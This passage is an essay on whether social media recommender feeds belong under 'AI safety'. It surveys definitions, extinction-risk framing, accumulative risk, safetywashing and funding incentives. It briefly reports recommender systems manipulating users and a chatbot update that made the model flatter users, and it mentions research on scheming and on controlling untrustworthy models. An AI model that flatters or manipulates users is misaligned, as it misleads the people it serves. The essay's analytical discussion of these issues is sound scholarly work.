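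That last judgement depends on the starting point. Safety engineers have always counted deaths, and extinction is the death of everyone. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes people losing control of their own future, but only that part is new. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that people have used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. By that usage, biased software and unhealthy feeds were added later to a term that already covered extinction.

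*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting organised with Columbia University, mentions a similar dispute about whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A car can protect its passengers while its exhaust harms people along the road. Similarly, a feed can please its users while making them more hostile to their neighbours. The engineer's definition can settle whether this is a safety issue only after someone has decided who counts as part of the surroundings.

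### A separate name for extinction

Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" as a broader label that also covered problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This probably made their subject more respectable, but it also meant that someone could be an AI safety researcher without thinking about extinction. Some of the people worried about extinction then switched to "AI existential safety" or "alignment" to make their meaning clear. Many now use "AI safety" to mean extinction risk again, while official reports use it much more broadly.

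A separate name lets funders who want to prevent extinction check whether their money went to that purpose, and it lets researchers who disagree with a company's speech rules still work on keeping machines under control. Extinction also differs from other disasters because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who argued in 2023 that other problems with AI would no longer matter once everyone was dead.

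Extinction would be worse than a bad feed, as Tegmark argues, but it doesn't follow that a year's work on extinction prevents more harm than a year's work on feeds. That also depends on how likely extinction is and how much the work reduces the risk. Silva objects that the line between catastrophe and bias depends more on who is harmed than on how severely, and that anti-Black racism has been catastrophic by any reasonable measure.

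By contrast, *Astra* (2026), a catalogue of 37 kinds of AI safety risk in India, leaves out existential and catastrophic risks because they remain speculative in that country. It also leaves out some slow harms, such as a decline in people's memory and reasoning over decades.

Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva defined "safety" narrowly, as work on highly capable systems, much as companies' frontier frameworks do, and counted research on misinformation as ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 dealt mainly with scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities or keeping untrustworthy models under control. More than a third concerned interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

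The figure of 28 is too low to cover all the relevant work, because interpretability might help to prevent a catastrophe and AI companies publish much of their research outside conferences. But a field limited to research directly about catastrophes would be tiny. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that to grow, it would have to include research that serves other purposes too.

If AI safety covered only extinction risks, feeds would normally fall outside it. They could still be harmful, just as heart disease is harmful even though a cancer hospital doesn't treat it.

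### How small harms might add up

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for common ground in published research. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383 after reading them, and sorted those by eight types of risk. The most common type was noisy or unusual data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety extends the ordinary engineering work of making technology reliable, and that nobody should have to accept predictions of extinction to take part.

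Their method favoured this result. They searched for papers containing forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", which was bound to turn up a lot of work on noisy data. The search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where people discuss extinction most. They also dropped papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI, which may have excluded studies of recommender systems. Their review is good evidence that the field is broader than its public image, but weak evidence about whether feeds belong in it.

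Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the study of user tampering, links everyday harms to extinction more directly. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an accumulative route, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. She includes recommender systems among the technologies that create such social risks. Most writers on existential risk instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control.

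In her scenario, set in 2040, AI has spread convincing falsehoods, made surveillance routine and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who have learned to distrust what they read cannot cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A feed could add to this risk without causing any disaster itself. If the world faced one major crisis a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in permanent collapse, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. If feeds left people so distrustful that each crisis was a tenth more likely to end that way, the risk would rise to about 10.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who cares only about extinction might still care about feeds.

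Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

She also considers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share their warnings, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. These bodies would need to know how much damage is too much, which Kasirzadeh does not specify.

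For feeds, the accumulative argument lacks evidence linking political hostility to collapse. In the experiments on political feeds, changing the ranking changed people's feelings about the parties only slightly, and nobody knows whether a change of that size would make a country cope worse with a power cut. Without some estimate of that effect, the argument is a good reason to study feeds but doesn't show how urgent the problem is. It also applies equally to anything else AI does that weakens public trust.

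### Feeds as practice for advanced AI

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that fixing recommenders would help researchers learn to align much more capable machines. This is an argument for including feeds regardless of how much harm they do. Both kinds of system have to infer what people value from imperfect feedback, explain their choices and resist attempts to game them. A feed has millions of users and is constantly attacked by spammers and intelligence agencies, so researchers would soon find out which ideas failed.

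They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of it for advanced AI. To estimate the direct benefit, they started with the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the two gave about a 30% chance that an error in their model dramatically undermined the analysis.

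They also saw risks if the work succeeded. Pleasant, trustworthy feeds might persuade people to hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods behind those feeds stopped working on more capable systems. A company could also use the ability to reduce anger in a feed to increase it instead.

In the replies, a commenter, Rohin, found little evidence that recommenders did much harm, and thought anyone who mainly wanted to align advanced AI should work on that directly. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note agreeing that the evidence of harm was weak, but said their main argument did not depend on it. Someone who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how to measure whether it was aligned with users' interests, since people would surely prefer its suggestions to random ones. Another commenter said the problem was political, because the algorithms already maximised engagement, as their creators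 intended.

Later work supports part of the argument. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan studied manipulation by recommenders before they studied it in chatbots, and OpenAI repeated a mistake familiar from feeds when it released an update that made its chatbot flatter users. Researchers could therefore learn useful things about chatbots from feeds, although they might have learned as much by studying a feed's failures as by fixing the feed.

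Work on general-purpose AI has also helped research on feeds. Vendrov and Nixon expected feeds to improve as AI got better at understanding language, and researchers have since used language models to re-rank posts on X by the values or hostility they express. Researchers also have less need to practise on recommender systems as a substitute for general-purpose AI than they did in 2019, because Anthropic's staff can experiment on Claude itself and popular chatbots supply feedback on a huge scale.

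One participant in the discussion predicted that most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of what benefits users, even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth. Meta's record gives little support for this prediction. It kept a survey-based model that raised engagement on Reels but weakened one that lowered engagement on Facebook. Both decisions fit the commenter's view that the main obstacle is political, because even with better measurement, Meta still had to decide what it would give up.

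### Relabelling in both directions

A company can make its ordinary product work sound more important by calling it safety. Fearnley and Habli cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. Meta could easily describe better recommendations on Reels this way. They probably spare people some videos they would regret watching, but Meta also gained engagement. To justify the label, Meta would have to specify a harm and show that it had fallen.

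The opposite charge is that companies talk about distant disasters to avoid responsibility for present harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a field concerned only with future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a precedent in the American car industry. Manufacturers promoted driver education, traffic enforcement and road engineering, none of which addressed the design of the car. Ralph Nader's campaigning book then widened the meaning of safety to include vehicles as people used them. Like the car manufacturers, social media companies offer parental controls and content rules but leave the design of their ranking systems alone.

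It is harder to show that AI companies use talk of extinction for this purpose. If Meta hoped to avoid liability by leaving feeds out of its frontier framework, it failed, as its settlement with American states shows. Talk of extinction could still draw money and attention away from present harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument.

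Silva's figures allow a rough test of whether safety distracts from ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of conference papers and overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics might still have grown faster without competition from safety. These figures cover papers, not money or politicians' attention, where any distraction could be greater.

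Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the other side, that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to implement. This is often true, but it applies poorly to feeds, where an instruction like "give replies less weight" is precise. The difficulty is deciding how much engagement to give up for it.

### What turns on the word

Funding can depend on how research is described, even when the research itself is the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments on current models, while only one presents them as a way to prevent future catastrophes. A funder with a narrow view of safety would favour the paper that mentions catastrophes. Someone testing whether a recommender learns to change its users could honestly describe the work either way, and might have to choose the description more likely to get funded.

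The label also affects which experts people consult. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. The communities are not fully separate, because about half the researchers in the network had published work that used terms from both fields. But they rely on different evidence. In Silva's count, 1.1% of safety papers included studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Testing a feed requires volunteers, records of what they saw and months of follow-up. If a company gave its feeds to an existing AI safety team without adding social scientists, the team might lack the skills to run these tests.

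*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treats discrimination as a safety issue. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. That looseness helps politicians build coalitions, but regulators need to know which harms a company must prevent. The EU's Digital Services Act lists those harms, so it can impose duties on feeds without calling them AI safety duties.

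The word "safety" has more influence where companies write the rules themselves. Developers of advanced AI can make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that some definitions of harm used in these cases exclude anything short of catastrophe, and asks who should decide which hazards count. Companies can choose a wider scope. According to Silva, NVIDIA's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use. A social media company could include its feeds in the same way, without claiming that they threaten human survival.

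The effect on public trust is the hardest to judge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that people who doubt predictions of extinction will resist sensible safety measures because they associate the measures with those predictions. Albergotti worried that arguments about race would cost the field support. Both concerns are plausible, but neither comes with survey evidence. If either is right, it would help to name the particular danger, as Anthony Aguirre suggested. A parent could then support changes to children's feeds without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.
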